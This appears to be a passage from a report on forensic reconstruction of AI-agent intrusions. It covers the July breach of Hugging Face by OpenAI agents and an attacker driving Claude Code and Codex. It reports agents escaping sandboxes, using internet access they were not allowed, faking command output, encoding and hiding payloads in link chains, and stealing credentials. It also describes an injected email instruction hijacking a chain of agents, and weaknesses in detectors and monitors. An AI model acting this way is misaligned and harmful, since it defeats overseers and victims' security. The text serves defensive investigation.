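In June 2026 investigators obtained this kind of evidence from a real attacker. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by OALABS, the research group of the security company OpenAnalysis, describes how someone broke into a server and used it to attack others. The attacker ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server itself, so the session transcripts were on its disk. The owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning up. Wiping the machine first, a natural reaction, would have destroyed the transcripts.

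The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts, the agents' tool use and the models' reasoning. OALABS had Claude write a program to sort the sessions. The prompts showed how little the human had contributed, which a victim's logs can seldom show. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker preferred vague orders such as "recon this" and left Claude to do the rest.

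Prompts taken at face value are poor evidence of purpose, though. The attacker told the agents throughout that this was an authorized security test. The rest of the record shows that this was false, because the attacker also had Claude estimate what the stolen data was worth and list ways to make money from it.

When OALABS sorted the sessions by date, the early ones turned out to be a software developer's work on websites. Somebody had compromised the developer's machine on 2 February and copied the whole Claude installation to a server the attacker controlled on 16 February. From then on, the same folders held both the developer's transcripts and the attacker's. An investigator who assumed that one installation meant one user would have wrongly linked the two. If the attacker also used the developer's login, Anthropic's request log would have recorded the attacks under the developer's account.

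The same caution applies to the attacker's name. In one session the attacker asked Claude for help with a résumé that included a full name and location, and in another the attacker confirmed a home internet address. Help Net Security reports that the researchers combined this with other evidence and placed the attacker in Addis Ababa. Because the directory held two people's sessions, the résumé's value as evidence depends on how strong the reasons are for attributing its session to the attacker.

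The sessions recorded break-ins at 14 or more companies but did not confirm that the attacker ever made money. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had a similar problem with prompt logs it collected from various attackers. In one case, the logs showed that an AI had written a series of manipulative emails, but not whether anyone had sent them.

In another case, Talos recovered the attacker's standing instructions to the agent, the tools and their output, but no transcript. The instruction file was enough to establish the aim, since it described a process for extracting and testing credentials and then copying the code they unlocked. One output folder held 3,048 source files, which is good evidence that the tools had worked. Without the transcript, Talos could not follow how the attacker and the AI had developed the tools.

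### The price of keeping more

Storage is the smallest of the costs. Datta and colleagues estimated that ALASTOR's logs for 30 million requests a month would take up about 6.57 gigabytes after filtering and compression. They put the bill at $5.44 over three years, which covers keeping each month's logs for only one month. Keeping all the logs until the end of the three years would cost about $100 at the same price. The logs compress so well because a shop's functions repeat the same few actions, so an agent that keeps trying new things would presumably produce logs that compress less.

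Transcripts are not large either, and storing them takes much less effort than reading them. A million tokens of English take up about four or five megabytes, so the 1,300 transcripts that METR received would probably fit on a memory stick, even at several million tokens each.

How much ALASTOR slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. It made the shop's functions 13.74% slower on average and those of an application that handles security alerts 6.22% slower. A function that analyzes text took 99.8% longer, which added about 1.2 seconds per request. At ten requests a second, its monthly computing charge would rise from $66 to $131. Datta and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the many system calls the function made while reading and writing its data. Agents that search through files and compile code probably resemble the text function more than the shop, so a company that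 wants this level of detail from its agents' sandboxes should expect a slowdown well above the shop's 13.74% average.

The privacy risks of keeping detailed records are harder to measure. ALASTOR stores the contents of web requests and responses, which in an online shop can include card details. The OALABS directory exposed months of a developer's work to an attacker and then to investigators. Agents' folders can also contain live credentials. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of what four coding agents leave on disk, lists access tokens, account identifiers and API keys among the contents. A company that copies all its agents' folders into one archive to prepare for an investigation may make that archive a valuable target for intruders.

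Removing the credentials before archiving reduces that danger, but it also removes values that can connect two investigations, as two Hugging Face credentials did in July. A company can keep most of the benefit by replacing each credential with a fingerprint, a code computed from it that nobody can feasibly reverse. Two organizations that compute fingerprints the same way can then tell that they found the same credential without either storing it.

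## Putting fragments back together and in order of time

Before investigators can link records, they have to make them comparable by converting everything to one format, removing duplicates, correcting timestamps for clock errors and rejoining data that arrived in pieces. Investigating ordinary attacks takes this work too. *230,000 attacks. Seven adversary intents* (2025), a student project on attacks recorded by decoy servers, decoded 90,026 hidden scripts and standardized the timestamps before training any model to recognize what the attackers wanted. The July agents made the job much bigger by splitting so much of their material into pieces. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot afterward because every later step starts from the cleaned-up data.

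### One format, with nothing counted twice

A schema is a fixed list of fields, such as time, machine, account, action and result, that every converted record has to fit. The Elastic Common Schema and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework are public schemas, but someone still has to decide what goes in each field.

Even the time field takes some care. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, which documents a feature of its software for serving language models, includes a sample record with the time 1777312801000. This counts milliseconds since the start of 1970 and is equivalent to 18:00:01 UTC on 27 April 2026. A traditional Linux log on a machine in Berlin would show the same moment as "Apr 27 20:00:01", without a year or time zone. An investigator who took that for UTC would place the event two hours late.

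The timestamp in the sample record also marks when a request to the model ended, whereas many logs record when an action started. If the model took forty seconds to answer, the request could seem to come after events that it preceded. The schema therefore needs a field to indicate whether a timestamp marks the start or the end of an action.

NVIDIA's software records the name of each tool the model called but never the arguments, so its log might show that an agent ran a command without showing which one. The investigator should enter "not recorded" for the arguments, because a blank could also mean that the call had none.

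Two log records that look alike may be copies of one event or records of two. A log collector that loses its connection may send the same batch twice, and an agent that retries a failed command creates a second, almost identical event. If the system gives each record a unique number, the investigator can tell these cases apart. Otherwise, deleting an apparent duplicate may remove the record of a real attempt.

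METR found another kind of duplicate when it built a database of messages from the July agents' transcripts. A message could appear in its writer's transcript and in the transcript of every agent that read it. METR merged these copies by matching writes with reads, but still ended up with about 110,000 messages, though it counted only about 70,000 messages and files on the message board itself. It expects that failed matches caused double counting about 2 to 10% of the time. It thinks a larger part of the excess came from messages that agents failed to post, for instance because they were too long. Those messages appear in the transcripts but not on the board.

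### Order without a shared clock

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in any of these cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first in it.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- There is some event c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the events are concurrent, which means that no chain of steps and messages could have let one affect the other. Concurrent events may have happened hours apart.

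The second rule holds whatever the clocks show, because nobody can receive a message before it is sent. Suppose one company logs sending a message at 10:00:20 and another logs receiving it at 10:00:05. The sending still came first, so the receiver's clock must be at least 15 seconds behind the sender's.

Messages sent in both directions can narrow down the difference between two clocks. In the invented example from the first section, Cedar's clock ran thirty seconds fast. An investigator with an accurate clock could discover this by posting a test note at 09:00:00.0. Cedar logs its arrival at 09:00:30.1 and sends a reply at 09:00:30.2 by its own clock, which reaches the investigator at 09:00:00.3. Neither message can have arrived before it was sent, so Cedar's clock is at most 30.1 seconds fast, based on the note, and at least 29.9 seconds fast, based on the reply. Clocks drift, so an exchange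 that both sides logged on the night of the break-in would be better evidence than a later test.

Lamport's rules order some of that night's events without any clock correction. For example, somebody had to create the note before anybody could read it. But to use the rules to tell whether the second agent read the note before it logged in at Alder, the investigator needs that agent's own record of its steps. Without that record, the order depends on the corrected clock. The correction moves the time the agent read the note from 02:16:10 to 02:15:40, twelve seconds before the login. If the correction could be off by more than twelve seconds, the order is unknown.

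Happening before is also weaker than causing, as Alder's nightly backup shows.

For a group of agents, each transcript can count as a process and each post on a shared board as a message. Knowing who read which post can therefore put much of the group's activity in order without any clock. Container resets complicate this. In the July runs, a reset could return an agent to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of its transcript and memory but leaving its posts on the board. METR found an agent reasoning about messages it had written but did not remember sending. Because its transcript showed it reading the messages but no longer showed it writing them, an investigator could easily look for another author.

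According to Cloudflare's *Known limitations*, the clock on its Workers service, which runs small cloud functions, doesn't advance until the function does some input or output. This security measure means that a long calculation can appear to take 0 milliseconds. Several steps in a row could presumably have the same timestamp, so the converted table should also keep each record's original position in its log.

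### Times for actions that had none

Comparing the July agents' actions with events elsewhere required knowing when those actions happened. METR's transcripts had only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct a timestamp for every action with the time and computing power available.

METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time. Some agents had run a command that prints the date, and others had received a web page with a current date attached, often because they had internet access that they weren't supposed to have. METR's program checked that each time came from the right kind of tool call, because a search for anything that looked like a date would have picked up many old ones. It also discarded any time that conflicted with the start and end of the run or the order of the transcript. For the early parts of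 some transcripts, METR also used the time when the agent's first post appeared on the message board.

Between two known times, METR assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If entry a has the known time t_a and entry b has the known time t_b, the estimate for an entry k between them is

t = t_a + (t_b − t_a)(k − a)/(b − a)

Suppose entry 100 happened at 12:00 and entry 160 at 12:30. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them (20 of 60 steps), so the formula gives a time of 12:10.

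The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that every step takes the same time. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis of the public traces that OpenAI's agents left, describes agents working in bursts separated by pauses. Suppose that entry 110 in the example started a program that ran for 25 minutes, and the other 59 steps shared the remaining five. Entry 120 would then have happened at about 12:26:37, more than 16 minutes later than estimated. The order within the transcript would still be right, but an investigator comparing the estimate with another company's log could match the entry to the wrong event.

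METR extended the line before the first known time or after the last only if at least four nearby known times fitted it well. Otherwise it used the approximate start or end time of the run. It also adjusted the method for container resets, though OpenAI redacted the details.

METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time, estimating it from the others around it, and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

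These figures overstate the method's accuracy for a typical action, because known times tend to cluster. If an agent checked the date three times in a minute and the test hid the middle time, almost any method could estimate it closely from the other two. The test included only points with known times on both sides, so it provides little evidence of accuracy in long stretches without known times, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. METR expects small errors in most of the places that matter, but warns that some estimates could be off by hours.

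In a second, much smaller check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions for METR, using sources outside the transcripts. METR's times were within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. The second ten are better evidence than the 139,000 of how accurate METR's estimates are for an ordinary action, but they are a small sample.

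Errors of a few minutes matter much more for deciding which agent had an idea first than for deciding on which day the attack peaked. METR found that at least three agents seemed to have faked the output of a command shortly before the agent whose announcement made the technique popular. They may have discovered it independently, or the estimated times may be wrong. In another case, the apparent faking came before the message board existed. METR thinks this is probably a mistake, possibly because of a misordered transcript or a bad time estimate.

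### From 1.2 million entries to about 70,000 messages

The message board had better timestamps than the transcripts, but most of its contents were in pieces. Agents posted by creating folders, and folder names had limited length. To share a file, an agent encoded it as text and split the text across hundreds or thousands of folder names. METR had 1,200,597 of these entries, all beginning with "zz". The agents used that prefix to keep messages at the top, because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

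Agents numbered the pieces in different ways. Some wrote the equivalent of "3 of 21", while others used only an index. METR first searched for entries that looked like parts of the same series, using patterns written mostly by AI agents. It sorted each series by its numbers, joined the encoded text, decoded it and tested whether the result was a valid file of some known type. The search patterns were deliberately too broad, so METR relied on decoding to rule out false matches, since a random collection of entries is very unlikely to decode into a working compressed archive.

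This produced 4,489 complete files from 619,366 entries. Another 1,366 groups, containing 428,803 entries, were clearly files but were incomplete or damaged. METR found all the pieces in most cases where an agent had stated how many there were. Some of the other files seem to be missing pieces because the agent stopped partway through posting.

The board therefore held about 6,000 files. METR puts the number of other messages at about 63,000, although the categories in its appendix add up to about 70,700. The lower figure may leave out automated logs and coordination messages, since the other categories add up to 63,363 for the days under investigation. Another 81,751 entries remained unsorted. METR believes most of these are more pieces of files, and that the unsorted entries include a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages.

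When the pieces of each file are put back together and counted as one item, files make up only about 8% of the items on the board. The largest category is agents sharing information and ideas, followed by questions and requests. Without this step, agents would seem to have used the board almost entirely to move files, because pieces of files made up 87% of the entries.

Hugging Face also had to rejoin messages. The agents passed commands and results through various public services in their own format, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes. Each message carried a sequence number and a checksum, a short value computed from the contents. An investigator can sort the parts by sequence number, then recompute the checksum to confirm that nothing is missing or out of place.

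The agents had also compressed and encrypted some of this material. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Hatagale (2026) reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the rest became readable after an AI model worked out the encoding and the key, which the agents had left in their own logs. Anyone who began linking records after the plain text search would have had only a quarter of these secrets to link them by.

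### Scripts spread over almost a million links

A group of outsiders rebuilt a large part of the agents' material from public records alone. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the work began on 11 September 2026, when staff at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public tools that scan web addresses for traces of this and found a scan of a dozen links from a link shortener, a service that replaces long web addresses with short ones.

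Each link led to a page with a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. The team followed the chain, joined the fragments and decoded them into a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain mentioned OpenAI's internal Artifactory. Either chain alone could have had some other explanation, but few parties had reason to write about both systems.

The agents had created almost a million such links. At first they could load web pages but not send data to them, and they used the links to help get around that limit. The Swarm traces team checked millions of addresses from the period of the attack and wrote programs to follow the chains. In two weeks the team decoded more than 80,000 payloads, the scripts and other data that the links carried. The agents had used hundreds of different encodings, and the keys to some encrypted payloads were in other chains,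 so the team couldn't decode each chain separately.

Each piece of a chain identifies the next, so the pieces can be put in order without a clock or numbering. A chain breaks more easily than a numbered series, though. If the fifth link is missing, nothing in the first four leads to the sixth, whereas pieces 6 to 21 of a numbered file keep their places even when piece 5 is lost. An investigator who has collected all the links from the period, as this team tried to do, may still find the rest as a second chain with no beginning, and can then try to fit the two together.

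The team told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads were duplicates of ones from its own investigation and that it had already revoked the credentials in them. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

That makes the match a useful check on both reconstructions, because Hugging Face had worked from the agents' logs and its own, while the outsiders had used public web pages. It also shows why investigators shouldn't simply throw duplicates away. Hugging Face learned nothing new from the payloads themselves, but it did learn something from their location, since anybody could have read them there. A cleaned-up table should hold each payload once and list every place where someone found it.

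The 80,000 payloads can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,613 recovered actions, because a stored script may have run many times, once or never. The chain gives the order of its pieces but not when anyone used the result.

Public services can help with the dates. HiddenLayer, which found two of the agents' dead drops, reports that upload times from its own monitoring platform span more than eight hours. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30,000 dated scans on a web security service that may have come from agents. The scans moved the earliest evidence of such activity back to at least 6 March 2026. A dated scan of a link shows that the link existed by then, but not when an agent created it.

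### 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters

Hugging Face's own reconstruction runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The daily counts and descriptions below come from noze's account of it.

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a way to pass commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Looking for ways in |
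| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The totals for 10 and 13 July are almost equal, but the 13 July total covers only about 14 hours, so the hourly pace was about two thirds higher on that last day. The counts include only what Hugging Face recovered, so a low daily count may be partly due to fewer surviving logs.

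Nobody can read 17,613 actions closely during an emergency. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. A common method replaces the parts of commands that vary, such as random names and numbers, with a placeholder, then groups the commands that are now identical. This can reduce a thousand attempts to guess an address to one line.

The replaced part of a command sometimes matters. Suppose an agent uses the same command to read 39 ordinary system files and one file that contains a password. With the file names replaced, the cluster looks like 40 routine reads. Keeping the names would make the password file visible but bring back most of the clutter. Grouping can also hide a success among failures, unless the investigator puts commands with different results in different clusters.

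Rare steps are easy to miss even when the clusters are sound. Hatagale reports that only 56 of the recovered actions, or 0.3%, involved sending data out. If those actions fell into clusters of average size, they would fill about 20 of the 6,280 clusters. Someone who read 100 clusters chosen at random would have roughly a 73% chance of missing all of them and so overlooking the theft.

Clusters can also hide who acted and when. The July agents copied one another's commands, so one cluster could contain the work of several agents on different days. If the investigator keeps only the cluster's first time and a count, they can't put the later actions in order. Each cluster should therefore link to the original actions, each with its own time and source.

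## Tracing cause and effect with provenance graphs

A time-ordered table can show that a process read a file a second before it started a shell (a program that runs typed commands), but not whether the two events were related. Operating-system audit records help because each one identifies the process that acted and what it acted on. A provenance graph joins these records into a network, so an investigator can follow recorded effects from one event to the next.

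### Nodes, edges and the time rule

A provenance graph is a pair G = (V, E). Every node in V has a type, usually process, file or network connection. Every edge in E has the form

e = (u, v, a, t)

and means that something passed from node u to node v through action a at time t. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, and when it writes a file, the edge runs the other way. When one process starts another, the edge runs from parent to child.

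Effects can't come before their causes, so a path of edges e₁, e₂, …, eₖ is consistent only if t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ, where tᵢ is the time of eᵢ. This rule applies Lamport's happened-before order to files and processes. As in Lamport's order, an edge from u to v shows only that u could have affected v, since a process may read a file and then ignore it.

Each node needs an identifier that stays unique. For a process, the identifier must include its machine and start time as well as its process number. *HunterAgent* identifies a file by the number the disk assigns to it, so renaming the file doesn't create a new node. A connection is identified by its two addresses, two ports and protocol. Coarser identifiers make the graph smaller but can combine distinct items into one node. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got 4,463 nodes when they identified connections by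 destination address alone, and 24,623 from the same logs when they included the port.

### Searching backward and forward

A backward search starts from a suspicious edge and finds everything that could have contributed to it:

1. Give the node where the suspicious edge begins a deadline equal to that edge's time.
2. For each node with a deadline, collect every edge that arrived before the deadline.
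3. Give the node at the start of each collected edge a deadline equal to that edge's time. If it already has one, keep the later of the two.
4. Repeat until there are no new edges and no deadline changes.

A forward search starts from an origin and finds everything it could have affected:

1. Give the origin a start time, such as the moment an attacker's file appeared.
2. For each node with a start time, collect every edge that left it after that time.
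3. Give the node at the end of each collected edge a start time equal to that edge's time. If it already has one, keep the earlier of the two.
4. Repeat until there are no new edges and no start time changes.

*SoK: History is a Vast Early Warning System* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits BackTracker as the first system to use this approach to investigate an intrusion.

The following invented example has eight nodes and resembles the way into Hugging Face, where agents got in through datasets that a server processed.

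| Edge | Time | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01 | Outside address A | Upload service | Receive data |
| 2 | 10:00:02 | Upload service | Dataset file | Write |
| 3 | 10:00:05 | Worker | Report file | Write |
| 4 | 10:00:10 | Dataset file | Worker | Read |
| 5 | 10:00:11 | Worker | Shell | Start process |
| 6 | 10:00:12 | Token file | Shell | Read |
| 7 | 10:00:14 | Shell | Outside address B | Send data |
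| 8 | 10:00:20 | Report file | Worker | Read |

Suppose an alert flags edge 7, the shell's connection to address B. The backward search gives the shell a deadline of 10:00:14, so it adds the token file and the worker. The worker's deadline is 10:00:11, when it started the shell. The worker had read the dataset by then, so the search continues to the dataset, the upload service and address A. The search leaves out the report file because the worker read it nine seconds after starting the shell.

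A forward search from the dataset, with a start time of 10:00:02, reaches the worker, the shell and address B. It again excludes the report file, this time because the worker wrote that file before reading the dataset. Without the time rule, both searches would have included the report file.

The forward search also misses the token file because nothing flowed into it from the dataset, even though the intruder may have stolen the token. To find what an intruder may have taken, an investigator has to search backward from the point where data left. Even then, the graph shows only that the shell read the token and later sent something, which may not have been the token.

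Investigators can narrow the results by keeping only the nodes that appear in both searches. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) use attack labels made this way, with a forward trace from the attack's root causes and a backward trace from its final effects. They note that these labels can exclude failed exploits and reconnaissance, because these don't lead to the final effect. This is a serious loss in an agent campaign, as is ALASTOR's omission of failed system calls.

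### Dependency explosion

The example is easy partly because the worker handled only one dataset, but a real worker may run for weeks. The operating system can record what goes into a process and what comes out, but not what happens inside. Inam and colleagues explain that an investigator therefore has to assume every output depends on every earlier input. If a worker reads 500 files and then writes 500, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 possible dependencies. If each output came from just one input, only 500 of those dependencies, or 0.2%, are real.

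The time rule still leaves many false links. If the worker alternates between reading and writing, its first output can depend on one input, its second on two, and so on, for a total of 125,250 possible links for 500 files. More than 99% of these are false. A backward search from a shell that the worker started after its 500th file would return all 500 files and everyone who had uploaded one.

The most direct remedy is to split the process into units of work. Inam and colleagues describe BEEP, which analyzes practice runs of a program to find its main loop, then modifies the program to signal the start of each pass through it. If each pass handles one file, the 250,000 possible dependencies shrink to the 500 real ones. But someone has to modify the program before the attack. Splitting the process can also cause the tool to miss real links. For example, if one pass changes a setting in memory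 that affects the next, the tool may miss that link unless it tracks that memory too.

OmegaLog uses the logs that programs already write, so the programs don't have to be modified. It analyzes a program's compiled code to find where it writes log messages, intercepts those messages as the program runs, and attaches them to the operating-system graph. A web server's log might show where one request ended and another began, which separates the units of work. Logs can also supply details that the operating system doesn't record, such as an email address or the server's response code. OmegaLog's developers report an average slowdown of 4%, though another version of their abstract gives 12%. The method depends on the program logging something useful at the right moments.

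Another approach keeps the false dependencies but ranks the paths, so that an analyst reads the strangest ones first. NoDoze, which Hassan and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this by counting how often each step has happened before. For an edge e from u to v with action a, it computes

M(e) = Freq(u, a, v) / Freq(u, a)

which is the share of u's past actions of type a that involved v. It then multiplies along the path P to get a regularity score, and subtracts the result from 1 to get an anomaly score:

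RS(P) = ∏ IN(uᵢ) · M(eᵢ) · OUT(vᵢ)

AS(P) = 1 − RS(P)

IN and OUT are values between 0 and 1 that reflect how regular the connections of the sending and receiving nodes normally are. In this example, they all equal 1. If the worker has started 10,000 processes and only ten were shells, starting a shell has M = 0.001. A path that combines this step with a common file read (0.9) and a fairly rare connection (0.1) has a regularity of 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00009 and an anomaly score of 1 − 0.00009 = 0.99991. A path whose steps have M values of 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9 has an anomaly score of about 0.19.

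Multiplying the scores of individual steps makes long paths look anomalous even when every step is ordinary. Twenty steps at 0.9 each would get an anomaly score of 0.88 (1 − 0.9^20), so NoDoze also adjusts for length. It has no way to account for a company whose own agents write new scripts all day, where unusual paths may be normal.

Companies also discard records to keep the graph manageable, and *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) merges repeated edges for the same reason. Inam and colleagues compared eight ways of reducing logs, using test data from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The most aggressive removed 87.3% of the data, and all eight together removed only 90.7% because they mostly discarded the same records. Filtering combined with ordinary compression made the logs 185 times smaller. However, heavier filtering tended to make attacks harder to detect, so it is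 safer to start with compression.

### From explaining attacks to detecting them

Both searches need a starting point. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) argued that the detailed history in a provenance graph also made it well suited to finding intrusions. Many later detectors learn what a machine's graph looks like during a period without attacks and flag whatever differs.

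UNICORN (2020) keeps compact running summaries of the graph, which lets it monitor a machine for a long time. It raises alarms about the graph as a whole, so an analyst still has to find the part that matters. KAIROS (2024) uses a neural network that accounts for how the graph changes over time. The network gives each edge an anomaly score, and KAIROS uses the scores to flag suspicious periods.

NodLink, also from 2024, scores processes and tries to connect the suspicious ones. It treats this as a Steiner tree problem, which means finding the tree with the lowest total edge weight that joins a given set of points, passing through other points if necessary. The tree is more useful for reconstruction than a list of separate alarms because it shows how the suspicious processes might be connected.

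### What happened when others checked the results

Published tests of these detectors often reported near-perfect scores. Most used data from DARPA's Transparent Computing program, in which teams attacked monitored machines in planned exercises. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), DARPA released data from Engagement 3 in 2018 and Engagement 5 in 2019. The attacks therefore predate AI agents. Engagement 3's Theia dataset covers a single machine running Ubuntu 12.04, so it can't be used to test whether a tool can follow an intruder between machines.

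*What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) found that the data also make detection too easy. Much of the ordinary activity is synthetic and repeats at predictable intervals, so detectors easily recognize it as harmless. Many attack steps are unlike anything in the training data, so they stand out more than a careful intruder's would.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as part of an attack. Some had labelled every node within two steps of a known malicious one as malicious, or everything that descended from it. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) reports a manual check of the DARPA documentation against the logs, which found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

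The scoring method can greatly change a detector's measured precision. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined 994 alarms that the detector ThreaTrace raised on the CADETS dataset. Only seven fell on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list labelled as malicious, a precision of 0.7%. The usual scoring method counts a labelled node as found if an alarm falls within two steps of it, and ignores false alarms within that distance. By that method, the same alarms have a precision of 93.8%. An analyst who trusted the higher figure would expect nearly every alarm to point directly to the attack.

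Bilot and Pasquier use a stricter measure called attack detection precision (ADP). It credits a detector with finding an attack once the detector flags at least one malicious node, and averages the share of attacks found across different levels of precision. A score of 1 means the detector found every attack without false alarms. On CADETS, they reported near-perfect scores for both the complex detector Orthrus and the much simpler Velox, which relies on text such as file paths and commands. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple neural network matched the best existing detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets.

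Moon and colleagues got much lower numbers when they averaged over repeated training runs and didn't use the test answers to pick which version of a model to report:

| Engagement 3 dataset | KAIROS | NodLink | Orthrus | Velox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CLEARSCOPE | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| THEIA | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In the four Orthrus and Velox setups studied most closely, using the test answers to choose a version raised average ADP by 0.16 to 0.33. The table doesn't show each detector's best result. Velox, for example, scored 1.00 on CADETS with a different way of representing file paths. But results vary so much between runs and datasets that none of these detectors looks dependable. NodLink's scores across five runs on CADETS ranged from 0.00 to 0.67.

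Finding one node from an attack is also much easier than recovering the whole attack. Guerra and colleagues measured both on four Engagement 3 datasets, using audited labels. On CADETS, Velox could alert an analyst that something was wrong but recovered almost none of the attack. Its alarms were correct 88% of the time on average, but its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of malicious processes found, was only 0.007, where 1 is perfect.

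They also tried a simple allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path didn't appear in training. It had the best F1 on all four datasets at the chosen alarm thresholds, ahead of every neural network. Its scores ranged from only 0.006 to 0.273, so the result is more a sign of problems with the tests and the other detectors than a reason to use an allowlist. An allowlist would miss the shell in the example above if the machine had ever run one before.

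More complete records may matter at least as much as a better detector. In the Theia dataset, 87% of the fields for paths, commands and network addresses contain data, compared with 24 to 53% in the other three datasets. The researchers' own model, Theseus, reached an F1 of 0.623 on Theia when they lowered its threshold. However, they chose that threshold by trying several on the test data, which an investigator couldn't do during a real attack.

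Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors, including KAIROS and NodLink, on attacks staged in a Windows sandbox and a Linux sandbox, and on logs from customers of two commercial security services. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious node above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For the attack in the Windows sandbox, training on a real customer's machine instead of the sandbox itself cut average AUC from about 87% to 60%. Training on the Linux sandbox cut it to 49%. They conclude that detectors transfer poorly between platforms, but for the attack in the Linux sandbox, training on the Windows sandbox instead raised average AUC from 51% to 64%. The variety of the training data may matter as much as the platform.

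They also tested the detectors on a real cryptocurrency-mining attack that affected more than 2,000 cloud machines. On one of these machines, NodLink found 86% of the malicious nodes, while the other four detectors had AUCs between 39% and 64%. NodLink also raised nearly 40,000 false alarms. Most of the alarms were repeats, because each run of a program creates a new node. In one set of results, 27,329 correct alarms came from 112 distinct items and 39,817 false ones from 321. An analyst who grouped them would have had at most 433 items to check, about a quarter of them malicious.

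On a machine whose ordinary activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless nodes even though there was no attack. Machines where staff use coding agents probably behave much like that one, so for a long agent campaign it seems safer to use these detectors to suggest starting points for the two searches than to treat their output as the reconstruction.

### Adding agents, messages and tool requests

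An ordinary provenance graph might show a process querying a staff database and another sending email, without showing that an agent asked for both. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, add that layer in a system called AScope. They define the graph as G = (V, E, A), where V now includes agents, and A holds extra information about nodes and edges, such as whether a message contains a password. Each event has the form

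e = (l, s, r, o, t)

where l is the layer that recorded it (application or operating system), s the subject, r the relation, o the object and t the time. The new relations cover one agent calling another, an agent replying, and an agent starting or ending a process. The older ones cover processes starting other processes, reading and writing files, and using the network.

In Cai and colleagues' example, an outside email contains a hidden instruction. A planning agent reads the email and asks a second agent to fetch staff addresses and a third to send messages to them. Each step looks like office work, but the full path leads from a stranger's email to an internal phishing campaign. AScope scores such paths for sensitive data and untrusted destinations, then passes the highest-scoring paths to a language model that checks them against the user's original request.

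Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios they built themselves, each with about 2,000 log entries. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and flagged two benign ones, for an F1 of 85.3%. The same language model had an F1 of only 21.9% when given the raw logs without a graph, so most of the benefit came from connecting the records.

AScope did worse at recovering complete paths, finding 13 of 23. The paper reports three false paths and an F1 of 66.7%, but its per-scenario results add up to four false paths, which would make the F1 65%. Many of the misses may come from AScope merging paths that share nodes. A merged path may be enough to raise an alarm, but an investigator who needs to know which agent did what would have to separate it.

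A second test used 645 published agent transcripts, without operating-system records. AScope and an existing tool, AlignmentCheck, each caught 284 of 288 successful attacks, but AScope raised 81 false alarms, compared with 35 for AlignmentCheck. AScope had trouble telling agents that had only received a malicious instruction from agents that had carried it out. Operating-system records might have resolved many of those cases.

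AScope connects the two layers by aligning their timestamps and matching identifiers. That should work in small scenarios where few things happen at once. When hundreds of agents run similar commands in the same second, matching by time alone could easily link a process to the wrong agent, so the agent software would need to record which process each tool request started.

### Where the path stops

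A graph can break even within one machine. In DARPA's Trace dataset, Guerra and colleagues couldn't link 59% of the raw events, mostly because those events referred to something other than a process, file or network connection. A missing record can also split the graph, as in the *HunterAgent* example. The attack may also have begun before the records did. In an information-stealing case that Xiao and colleagues studied, the intruder had arrived before anyone installed the monitoring, so no backward search could find how they got in.

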